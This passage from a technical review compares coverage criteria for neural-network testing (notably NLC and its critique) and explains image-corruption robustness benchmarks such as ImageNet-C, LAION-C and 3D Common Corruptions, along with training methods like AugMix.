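- whether outputs fall in crowded or sparse regions of that distribution.

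The other four requirements are practical. A criterion should be able to use information from the training data, run as matrix operations on a graphics card, update cheaply when new images arrive, and need no settings from the tester. According to the paper that introduced NLC, it meets all eight requirements and none of twelve earlier criteria does. This is unsurprising, since NLC was designed around the list.

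NLC rests on covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. For neurons i and j, it is the average, over all test images, of

(output of i − its mean) × (output of j − its mean).

When i and j are the same neuron, this is the neuron's variance. For a layer with m neurons, these values fill a table of m rows and m columns, the covariance matrix. NLC averages the absolute values of all entries in each layer's matrix and then adds up the layers:

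NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

In a layer of two neurons tested on two images, the first image might give the outputs (0, 0) and the second (4, 2). The means are then 2 and 1, the variances are 4 and 1, and the covariance is 2. The covariance matrix has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), so the layer contributes (4 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

To test NLC, Yuan and colleagues built test sets that they thought had an obvious ranking by quality. They made thousands of copies of 100 photographs, adding slight random noise to each copy. They argued that a set of these copies is less varied than the same number of real photographs, or even a tenth as many. The table shows how much each set added to the coverage from the training images, using the classifier ResNet-50 and small photographs.

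| Test set | NLC | Neuron coverage, t = 0.5 | k-multisection, k = 100 | Surprise coverage (buckets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real photographs | 1.03 | 0.75% | 8.5% | 146 |
| 100,000 noisy copies | 0.47 | 2.10% | 28.4% | 426 |
| 10,000 noisy copies | 0.05 | 1.14% | 27.0% | 307 |

NLC is the only criterion whose value is highest for the real photographs. It also rose for adversarial examples. A set of these made from the test photographs added 8.6 to NLC, compared with 1.0 for the unaltered photographs.

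### NLC as a guide for fuzzing

The same researchers used NLC to guide a fuzzer that blurs and stylizes images, changes their brightness and contrast, and moves, scales or rotates them. As a control, they ran a random search that keeps every changed image regardless of coverage. Each search stopped after 10,000 rounds or six hours.

| Guide | Errors among saved images, small photographs | Errors among saved images, ImageNet |
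|---|---|---|
| None (random search) | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 8 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood version) | 73 of 93 | 7,246 of 10,000 |
| Top-k neuron patterns | 5,983 of 9,380 | 7,190 of 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

The search guided by neuron coverage found fewer errors than the random search because it saved so few images, although a larger share of those images caused errors. The search guided by NLC found more errors than the random search, and a larger share of its images caused errors. Its errors on ImageNet were also more varied, covering 732 classes compared with 595 for the random search.

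This is the best evidence yet that a coverage criterion can help a search over ordinary image transformations. Kim and colleagues, who criticise much else about NLC, call this part of the work properly designed. The comparison still isn't quite even, because a guided search could try up to 50 changes before saving an image, while the random search kept its first attempt. Only the guided searches had a limit on pixel changes, borrowed from DeepHunter. Yuan and colleagues report that NLC did well on automatic measures of the images' naturalness, but they report no human check of the labels. Some images may be too distorted for anyone to label, since 9,975 of 10,000 fooled a good classifier.

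### More tests, less coverage

Kim and colleagues question whether NLC is a coverage criterion at all. Coverage records what a test set has exercised, and a further test can't undo that, so coverage should never fall when tests are added. NLC can fall. Suppose two images give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Two more images give +5 and −5, and the variance becomes

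(100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

The larger test set contains everything that the smaller one did, but its score is 37.5% lower.

Yuan and colleagues knew of this problem and added a rule that the score can only increase, but this makes the score depend on the order of the images. If +10 and −10 come first, the program ignores +5 and −5, and the score stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when +10 and −10 are added.

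Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the test images 20 times for each of three classifiers on two datasets. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on small photographs, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. These figures compare the extremes of 20 runs, so the typical difference between two runs is smaller. An effect of this size could easily reverse the ranking of two similar test sets, but it wouldn't change the ranking of real photographs and noisy copies, where the values differ by a factor of two or more.

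Adding up the layers also lets those with large outputs dominate the total. If one layer's outputs are ten times as large as another's, its covariances are a hundred times as large. In every case that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total, so a criterion meant to include all layers measured little besides the last. One could defend this weighting because deeper layers tend to respond to more meaningful features. The critics recommend reporting each layer separately. A tester would then see which layer has low coverage but could no longer always say which of two test sets is better, because each might have higher coverage in a different layer.

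The sum of absolute values also discards the pattern of the covariances, and it counts each covariance twice because the matrix is symmetric. As a result, adding images that a tester would normally want can lower the score. In the two-neuron example, the images with outputs (0, 0) and (4, 2) scored 2.25. Adding images with the two missing combinations, (0, 2) and (4, 0), leaves the variances at 4 and 1 but reduces the covariance to 0, so the score falls to 1.25.

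Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the matrix's determinant, which measures the volume the outputs occupy. In this example it rises from 4 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 0 to 4 × 1 − 0 = 4, as it should. They concede that the determinant takes longer to compute and can also fall when tests are added. It is also zero whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as the test set has images, or contains a neuron whose output never changes, which is a drawback for large networks.

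### Which test set is better?

The critique also covers the test sets that Yuan and colleagues ranked in advance. Kim and colleagues argue that noisy copies of 100 photographs can be varied inputs for a network even if they look alike to people. They compared how often neurons produced outputs of various sizes, and sets of copies made from 100 well-chosen or random photographs came close to the full test set on this measure. Their objection is weak for anyone who tests for rare conditions, because if none of the 100 photographs shows fog, none of the copies does either, however similar the overall neuron activity is.

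Kim and colleagues make a stronger objection to the other ranking. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that photographs with adversarial noise too weak to change any answer make a worse test set than the ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues checked this with 101 networks containing deliberate faults that imitate developers' mistakes. The noisy set exposed 46 of them and the ordinary set exposed 44. The noise pushes images towards the point where the network's answer would change, so a slightly damaged network is more likely to get them wrong. A difference of two networks is too small to show that the noisy set is better, and Kim and colleagues don't state the size of that set, which in the original experiment was a tenth the size of the ordinary one. But the result does show that the assumed ranking is not safe to use as a yardstick.

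One proposal is to compare nested test sets, where each set contains the previous one plus more images, so the larger set is always at least as strong. But testers would still need to compare sets of equal size to learn whether coverage adds any information beyond the number of images.

Two of the five critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped devise surprise coverage, one of the criteria that performed worse than NLC. Their possible bias doesn't affect the variance example, which anyone can check by hand.

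### The price of avoiding thresholds

Kim and colleagues' discussion implies three properties that a coverage criterion should have. Coverage shouldn't fall when tests are added, it shouldn't depend on their order, and it should have a maximum, so that a tester can set a goal and know when to stop. Yuan and colleagues add that the tester shouldn't have to choose any settings.

| Criterion | Never falls | Ignores order | Has a maximum | Needs no settings |
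|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Neuron boundary coverage | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Surprise, path and input distribution coverage | yes | yes | yes | no |
| NLC, plain formula | no | yes | no | yes |
| NLC, counting only increases | yes | no | no | yes |

Dividing outputs into regions gives testers a finite list of goals, so they can report a percentage covered and know when to stop, but the borders of the regions are usually arbitrary. A continuous measure such as NLC avoids these borders but provides neither a percentage nor a stopping point. Yuan and colleagues advise testers to make NLC as large as they can, and regard a value that has stopped rising as a sign that little remains to explore. The size of an NLC value means little by itself, since the same 10,000 photographs raised NLC by 1.03 on ResNet-50, 0.61 on MobileNet-V2 and 403.95 on VGG-16.

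Kim and colleagues found these defects only in NLC, but TensorFuzz has them too. The number of points it stores depends on the order in which outputs arrive. With a distance threshold of L = 0.5, the outputs 0, 0.4 and 0.8 leave two stored points if they arrive in that order, but only one if 0.4 comes first. This count also has no general maximum.

Some continuous measures would avoid part of the problem. Kim and colleagues mention one, the volume that the outputs have reached. For a single neuron, this could be the distance between its lowest and highest outputs. Outputs of +10 and −10 give a distance of 20, and adding +5 and −5 leaves it at 20, whatever order the four arrive in. This measure still has no obvious maximum, and it ignores gaps inside the range.

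Neuron boundary coverage takes its borders from the training data. This only appears to avoid the dilemma, because a single odd training image can shift the borders, which makes them almost as arbitrary. In the fuzzing experiment, the search guided by this criterion saved only ten of the small photographs and six from ImageNet, so a criterion can have all four properties and still be of little use for finding failures.

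### Have any of these criteria been tested on fog and blur?

Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers still don't agree on how to evaluate a coverage criterion. They list eleven ways of building test sets for such evaluations, such as mixing ordinary images with adversarial examples or varying the number of classes. Two of the eleven can include transformed images, but none is a set of natural corruptions at fixed severities. Kim and colleagues also observe that coverage researchers have concentrated on adversarial examples and given little attention to other inputs that a network gets wrong.

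Filter coverage, a criterion from 2021, treats each filter of a convolutional layer as a unit. It counts a filter as activated if more than half of the positions in its feature map are positive, which means at least five of the nine in a 3 × 3 map. A filter that responds only to a small, distant sign might be positive at one or two positions and would count as inactive, even though it had detected the sign. Guo and colleagues report that its designers evaluated their fuzzer by the number of errors it found and the variety of filters its images activated. Neither result shows how filter coverage relates to accuracy on a fixed set of foggy or blurred photographs.

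A simpler alternative is to select images by the classifier's uncertainty, which requires only its output probabilities. Guo and colleagues cite two comparisons, by Weiss and others and by Ma and others, in which uncertainty measures did better than coverage at choosing images for testing or retraining. However, Wang and colleagues found that one version of surprise coverage ranked misclassified images higher than uncertainty did.

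A 2025 study by Zhou and others, also described by Guo and colleagues, comes closest to testing with transformed images. It measured how often a network violates a metamorphic relation and compared this rate with coverage. Some coverage criteria correlated with the violation rate, but the correlations did not hold across different relations, datasets and test set sizes.

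## How is robustness to fog, blur and noise measured with a fixed test set?

A tester can measure a classifier's accuracy in conditions such as fog without examining its neurons, by applying a fixed list of corruptions to a labelled test set and counting the errors. A corruption is a transformation that degrades the image, and its severity is the strength at which the tester applies it. The tester creates all the images before running any network, so every network is tested on the same images.

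### ImageNet-C

The best-known set of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. It has 15 corruptions in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

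Gaussian noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the image. Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images in total.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the score is meant to measure robustness to corruptions a network hasn't been trained on. Developers may train with other distortions, and should state whether they used any from the test. They can use four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation) to choose between versions of a network. The rule is hard to apply strictly because it allows training with, for example, uniform noise, which is very similar to the Gaussian noise in the test.

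The benchmark's paper formally defines robustness to corruptions by weighting each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. The benchmark itself is not designed to match those frequencies and includes every corruption at every severity, so its score does not estimate how often a classifier will fail in use.

### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with a reference network, the 2012 classifier AlexNet. The corruption error (CE) for one corruption is

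CE = (sum of the network's error rates at severities 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 results. A lower value is better, and AlexNet itself scores 100%.

The error rates in this example are invented:

| | Clear | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 | Fog 5 | Sum in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% | 375 |
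| Network A | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 300 |
| Network B | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 250 |

Network A has a corruption error of 300/375 = 80% and network B has one of 250/375 = 67%. Fog adds the same 10 to 50 percentage points to the error rate of both, so B's lower score comes entirely from making fewer mistakes on clear photographs, not from greater robustness to fog.

The relative corruption error corrects for this by subtracting the clean error rate at every severity, for the network and the reference alike. What remains is 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 150 for all three networks, so A and B both score 100%, the same as the reference. (The formula in the paper lacks the brackets that would make this clear, but the published scores only fit if one subtracts the clean error five times.)

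The relative score can also mislead. A program that labels every photograph "street sign", one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, is wrong 99.9% of the time with or without fog, so its relative corruption error is 0, a perfect score. The two scores and the clean error rate have to be read together.

### The scores in 2019

These are some of the results that Hendrycks and Dietterich published with the benchmark:

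| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mean corruption error fell by almost a quarter, while relative mean corruption error rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the gain came mostly from better overall accuracy and that robustness itself had barely changed. This doesn't hold for every network. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but fewer on corrupted ones, and ResNeXt-101 improves on AlexNet on both measures.

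ResNet-50's mean corruption error of 76.7% is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, so it is not the share of images misclassified. Multiplying ResNet-50's 15 scores by AlexNet's error rates shows that it misclassified about 61% of the corrupted images.

### Where newer models stand

Many of today's image networks have trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web, and ImageNet-C has become much easier for them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 models and found that the stronger ones' scores had levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes. Large models lost little accuracy as the corruptions became more severe. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its network, trained without labels, had the best ImageNet-C result in a comparison with strong models such as SigLIP 2. In that test, the network's weights stay fixed, and only a linear classifier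 on top learns the ImageNet labels.

Noise still lowers the accuracy of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. *SwordBench* (2026) charts CLIP's accuracy for 19 corruptions at each severity. The drop is visible from severity 3 for Gaussian noise and from severity 4 for shot noise. Only these two corruptions lowered accuracy consistently across different versions of the network.

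Li and colleagues doubt that high scores on ImageNet-C still mean what they used to. LAION, a web collection on which many networks have trained, contains plenty of blurred, noisy, foggy and badly compressed pictures. A network that does well may have learned to cope with unfamiliar damage, or it may simply have trained on the same kinds of damage. They support this in three ways:

- They searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and easily found similar pictures.
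- Models do much better on ImageNet-C than on a new set of stranger distortions.
- The Fréchet Inception Distance, computed here with a CLIP network, is about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and the new set.

The second argument is weak by itself because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. The other two show that LAION resembles ImageNet-C, but not how much the resemblance helps. Measuring that would require training the same network on LAION without the damaged pictures.

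The objection is serious if the tester uses the score to predict how a classifier will handle conditions that nobody thought of. If the tester only wants to know whether the classifier recognises signs in fog, training it on foggy pictures is not a drawback.

### LAION-C

The new set, LAION-C, has six distortions that Li and colleagues expect to be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour.
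- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short coloured strokes.
- Glitched moves regions sideways and shifts the colour channels apart.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes small pieces of other photographs over it.

Each corruption has five intensities. The photographs come from ImageNet and belong to 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat", so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 6%. The table shows the accuracy in percent, averaged over the intensities.

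| | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Stickers | Shapes | Checkerboard | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 29.1 | 34.3 | 53.1 | 47.0 |
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| ViT-H, trained on LAION | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 24.6 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 36.5 | 54.2 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
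| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 60.9 | 84.4 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 19.9 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models from 2024 that OpenAI and Google have since replaced, so their rows don't show how current products perform.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform people on unfamiliar distortions, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier. The human figures come from 19 students, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. Each student judged 600 pictures, with one distortion in the first half and another in the second. About six people therefore judged each distortion, and the "best person" row must combine several students' results.

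The models' lead comes from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. The best person still beat every model on the mosaic and the glitched pictures, though by only half a point on the glitched ones. The stickers hide about 66% of the object at the lowest intensity and 92% at the highest, so a network that still gets the answer right is probably using the background. For example, water around a hidden object suggests a boat. The background would not help with traffic signs, because the street behind a stop sign looks much like the street behind a yield sign.

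People and models also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measure this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. κ is their agreement above chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If each is right half the time, they would agree on 50% of the images by chance, so if they agree on 65%, κ is (0.65 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3. Between people and models, κ stayed below about 0.45.

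The highest intensity is set, by design, so that either people or a mid-sized network do no better than chance. Many of the strongest images would therefore fail Riccio and Tonella's standard for a valid input, which requires that a person can name the object. The images still contain some information about the class, though. When Li and colleagues trained the ViT-H network on distorted copies of other ImageNet photographs, its accuracy rose from 19% to 90% on the strongest vertical lines and from 15% to 48% on the strongest mosaics. The experiment also shows how quickly such a benchmark loses its value once developers train on it, which is why Li and colleagues ask them not to.

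ImageNet-C is still useful for ranking models. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, Kendall's τ between ImageNet-C and the other benchmark was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means the two benchmarks ranked about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

### What the average hides

An average over 15 corruptions hides large differences between them. ResNet-50 misclassified about 32% of the images with changed brightness, 54% of the foggy ones and 77% of those with impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a small network, is slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean photographs. It also does slightly better in fog, with a corruption error of 97%, but much worse on JPEG compression, with 134%.

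The average also depends on the reference network. AlexNet got 56.5% of the brightness images wrong and 92.3% of those with impulse noise. Because the score divides by these error rates, reducing error by one percentage point on brightness improves the score 1.6 times as much as the same reduction on impulse noise. That ratio reflects the strengths of a network from 2012 and is unrelated to how important the two conditions are.

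A model's measured robustness also depends on which corruptions the test set includes. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) says that two corruptions overlap if networks that resist one tend to resist the other. ResNet-50's scores on the three kinds of noise are 80%, 82% and 83%, so ImageNet-C may largely be counting one ability three times. The four kinds of blur could also count one ability repeatedly, and they may favour certain designs. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Tu and colleagues of 84 CLIP models under ten corruptions, which found that the image encoder's architecture strongly affected a model's sensitivity to blur.

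Testing on a varied list of corruptions can reveal a method's side effects. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a noise-removal filter to the images before passing them to ResNet-50, the mean corruption error rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that the filter blurred fine detail in images that had no noise.

### What does severity 3 mean?

The five severities have no common unit across corruptions. Severity 3 fog and severity 3 defocus blur each fall near the middle of a range that the designers chose, but they aren't necessarily equally strong. Hu and colleagues found that the severities don't match the limits of human vision either. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because it often obscures the object.

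The size of the change in the pixels is a poor guide to how much a corruption harms a detector. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis and colleagues compared the root-mean-square change each corruption made to the pixels with the share of its performance that a detector kept. The correlation was 0.45, so the detector tended to do better on corruptions that changed the pixels more. Fog and brightness alter every pixel but preserve local structure, whereas impulse noise alters only a few pixels but greatly reduces performance. Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images, also correlated only weakly with performance, at 0.48.

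Plotting the error rate against severity for each corruption is more informative than averaging over the five severity levels. Two classifiers can have the same average error rate in fog even if one gets steadily worse and the other works well up to severity 3 and then misclassifies almost every image.

### Compression and image size

ImageNet-C is stored as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also contains slight compression errors. A tester who builds a similar set can check how much the compression matters by saving the unaltered photographs in the same format and testing the classifier on those too.

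Resizing a corrupted image can change the severity of the corruption. Suppose a tester adds independent noise to every pixel and then halves the picture's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels. The averaging halves the standard deviation of the noise that reaches the classifier. If the tester shrinks the picture before adding the noise, the classifier receives the noise at full strength. Enlarging a noisy picture turns single noisy pixels into soft blotches. These effects can affect comparisons between the networks in the LAION-C study, which take images from 224 to 560 pixels across. A score should be published with the image size at which the tester applied the corruption and a description of any later processing.

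### Corruptions that use the distance of objects

ImageNet-C's fog and blur treat near and distant objects alike. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) offers 20 corruptions, most of which take the scene's geometry into account. Its fog uses the scattering model, so it thickens with distance. Its defocus blur divides the scene into layers by distance, keeps one region sharp and blurs each layer more the farther it is from that region. Its motion blur combines views from a virtual camera moving through the scene.

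ImageNet has no depth data, so Kar and colleagues estimate the depth from each photograph with a network called MiDaS. To check this approach, they made 1,280 corrupted indoor images with both the true and the estimated depth. A test network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. That network predicted surface orientation rather than class labels, so the result only indirectly supports using estimated depth with classifiers. Depth estimated from a single photograph also has no reliable scale in metres, so fog added using it does not correspond to a known visibility.

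To make the new severities comparable with the old ones, Kar and colleagues adjusted each corruption that has a counterpart in ImageNet-C until its average SSIM at each severity matched the counterpart's. SSIM is only loosely related to performance, so two corruptions matched this way need not be equally hard for a classifier.

The classifiers that Kar and colleagues tested on ImageNet photographs lost a good deal of accuracy under the new corruptions. Their general ranking resembled the one on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. For example, ANT, a method of training with noise, beat a rival method, AugMix, on ImageNet-C, but the two did about equally well on the new set. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that their list of corruptions is not exhaustive and that they did not balance the types.

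With a full 3D model of a room, the program can also move the camera until one object partly hides another. In a segmentation test, one network's results for a fridge hardly changed until half of the fridge was hidden, while its results for a couch got steadily worse as more of the couch was hidden. A test at one fixed amount of occlusion could have missed this difference.

### The detection benchmark

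*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* applies ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to three detection datasets. A detector locates and names the objects in a picture. It is usually scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Michaelis and colleagues average this score over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, then divide by the score on clean images to get the relative performance under corruption, without using a reference network.

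| Faster R-CNN detector on | Clean score | Average under corruption | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The clean score on Pascal VOC uses a more lenient rule for how closely a detected box must fit the object, so it isn't comparable with the others. The large relative loss on Cityscapes may have to do with its many small objects.

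This relative score is a ratio, whereas the one for ImageNet-C is based on differences, and the two can disagree. On COCO, a version of the detector with a stronger image network scored 41.3 on clean images and 23.4 under corruption. It lost 17.9 points, close to the weaker version's 18.1. The two versions are therefore almost equally robust by the difference, but the ratio rises from 50% to 57% with the stronger network. Readers comparing "relative robustness" between papers need to check which kind of score each one uses.

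Michaelis and colleagues also tested the Cityscapes detector on a set with depth-based fog, whose strength is measured as visibility in metres. The score fell from 36.4 in clear weather to 30.2 at a visibility of about 600 m, 25.1 at 300 m and 18.7 at 150 m. An engineer can use these figures to decide in what weather a system may operate, but cannot use an average over fog, pixelation and 13 other corruptions for this purpose.

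### A fixed set or a search?

A fixed set is much better than a coverage-guided search for comparing classifiers. DeepHunter produces different images for each network, so finding 500 errors on one and 300 on another doesn't show which is more robust. On ImageNet-C, both classifiers receive the same 50,000 photographs with fog added at severity 3. A difference of one percentage point in their error rates is 500 images, which is more than chance is likely to produce. Each image keeps the label of the original photograph, although that label may no longer be reasonable at the highest severities.

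A fixed test set can only reveal failures on the images it contains. ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, so it has no images that are both foggy and blurred, and a classifier that handles each corruption alone may fail on the combination. Even without neuron coverage, a search can combine transformations, try strengths between the fixed severity levels, and keep altering an image of one stop sign until the classifier mislabels it.

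If a search finds that a classifier misreads signs in a certain condition, such as a mixture of fog and blur, testers can add that condition to the next fixed set. To compare classifiers fairly, they should apply it to a fresh sample of signs rather than reuse the failing images. If the search found 200 images that one classifier misreads, that classifier scores 0% on them by construction, and almost any other will look better.

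## Does training on transformed images make a classifier more robust?

A developer who learns that a classifier misreads stop signs in fog will usually add images of foggy signs to the training data. This kind of data augmentation nearly always helps with the added effect, but it may not help with rain, blur or another kind of fog, and it may reduce accuracy on clear images. A convincing experiment therefore tests the retrained network on photographs that were not used in training, in either original or transformed form, and includes at least one effect that was missing from training.

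### The testing tools' own results

Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch, one of their three steering networks. They made foggy and rainy versions of the frames from a single recording in the Udacity dataset, then added a random 66% of these to the original training data. They tested the network on the other 34% and on the unaltered versions of those frames.

| Test frames | Mean squared error before | After |
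|---|---|---|
| Foggy | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Rainy | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The error fell by 44% in fog and 46% in rain. However, neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so many foggy test frames probably had a near-copy in the training set with the same artificial fog. The network may have learned that stretch of road, although the error on unaltered frames should then have fallen by more than 0.01. After retraining, the error was lower in rain than on unaltered frames, which suggests that the network adapted to the rainy training frames rather than learning to ignore rain. The experiment shows that one steering network can learn to handle the fog and rain generated by one program. It provides no evidence about neuron coverage, because Tian and colleagues chose the retraining images at random.

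Pei and colleagues added 100 images from DeepXplore to the 60,000 original training images and retrained each of three digit classifiers for five more epochs (passes through the training data). They labeled the new images by majority vote among the networks. When DeepXplore has pushed one of three classifiers to a different answer, the image gets the label that the other two agree on. This saves manual work, but if those two are wrong, the retrained network learns the wrong label.

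Training on DeepXplore's images improved the networks' accuracy by 1 to 3% more than training on 100 randomly selected or 100 adversarial images. Digit classifiers like these usually get 98 or 99% of ordinary test images right, which leaves little room for a 3% advantage, so the result needs to be replicated on clearly described test images. It also doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because DeepXplore's images were generated differently from the others and had caused networks to disagree.

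### Training on one effect and testing on another

In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to other distortions. They trained classifiers on images with one distortion and compared them with people. The classifiers beat people on that distortion but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not make a classifier robust to uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. People find the two kinds of noise similar and cope with both.

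Training on one effect can make a network worse at handling another. Yin and colleagues (2019) explain this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by treating an image as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies represent brightness that changes slowly across the picture, and high frequencies represent differences between neighbouring pixels. Gaussian noise contains all frequencies, but photographs contain little at the high ones, so noise obscures fine detail first.

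Yin and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and low contrast. If four neighbouring pixels all have the value 100, noise might change them to 120, 80, 120 and 80, whereas fog might change them to 140, 141, 142 and 143. Averaging restores the value 100 in the noisy image but gives 141.5 in the foggy one. A network trained on noise learns to rely on broad patterns that survive such averaging. This also helps with blur, which removes fine detail, but fog and low contrast change the broad patterns themselves. Yin and colleagues recommend training on a varied set of transformations. They also recommend testing on a varied set, because a test set dominated by noise and blur would not reveal the lower accuracy on fog and low contrast.

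Adding noise to training images can still be useful if the developer chooses its strength well. In *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions*, Rusak and colleagues (2020) added Gaussian noise to half of the training images and left the rest clean to preserve accuracy on ordinary photographs. With a well-chosen strength, this method matched the best earlier results for the same network on ImageNet-C. Because that benchmark includes Gaussian noise, they also computed the average without the noise corruptions and still found a gain, though a smaller one. Such an average can improve even if accuracy on fog falls.

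They then replaced the fixed noise with a small network that learns which noise most reduces the classifier's accuracy. The network keeps adjusting the noise while the classifier trains on images with this noise. This method is ANT, which Kar and colleagues compared with AugMix.

### AugMix, step by step

AugMix, introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, combines many mild transformations. It excludes noise, blur and other operations that closely match the corruptions in ImageNet-C. For each training image, the program works as follows:

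1. Build three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the image, shearing it or reducing the number of brightness levels.
2. Apply each chain to the original image.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and blend the three results using these weights.
4. Draw another random number m between 0 and 1, and blend the original with the mixture, giving the original the weight m.

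Suppose a pixel has the value 60, and the three chains change it to 60, 100 and 200. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture is 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 100. With m = 0.4, blending the original with the mixture gives 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 100 = 84. Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognisable, and blending in the original counteracts this.

The program makes two such mixtures of each image and adds a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different answers to the original and its mixtures:

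total loss = ordinary loss on the original + λ · JS

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far several sets of probabilities are from their average. It is 0 when they are identical. Suppose a classifier with two classes, "stop" and "yield", gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.8 and 0.4 for the two mixtures. The average is 0.7, and JS is about 0.11. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues set λ to 12, so the consistency loss is 1.34, while the ordinary loss is 0.11. At this step, training mainly pushes the three predictions closer together.

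On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error, measured relative to AlexNet, from 80.6% to 68.4%. The error on clean photographs also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. On a similar benchmark of small photographs, a ResNeXt classifier's average error rate under corruption fell from 27.5% to 10.9%. AugMix's training excluded the corruptions used in these tests, so the gains on corrupted images are much better evidence of generalisation than DeepTest's result. However, the operations used in training may still resemble the excluded corruptions.

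### How similar are the training and test effects?

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured this similarity in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They run transformed images through a trained network and use its internal values as coordinates. Averaging over many images gives each transformation a position that depends mostly on the transformation and little on what the images show. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

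distance = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖position of a − mean position of the corruption‖.

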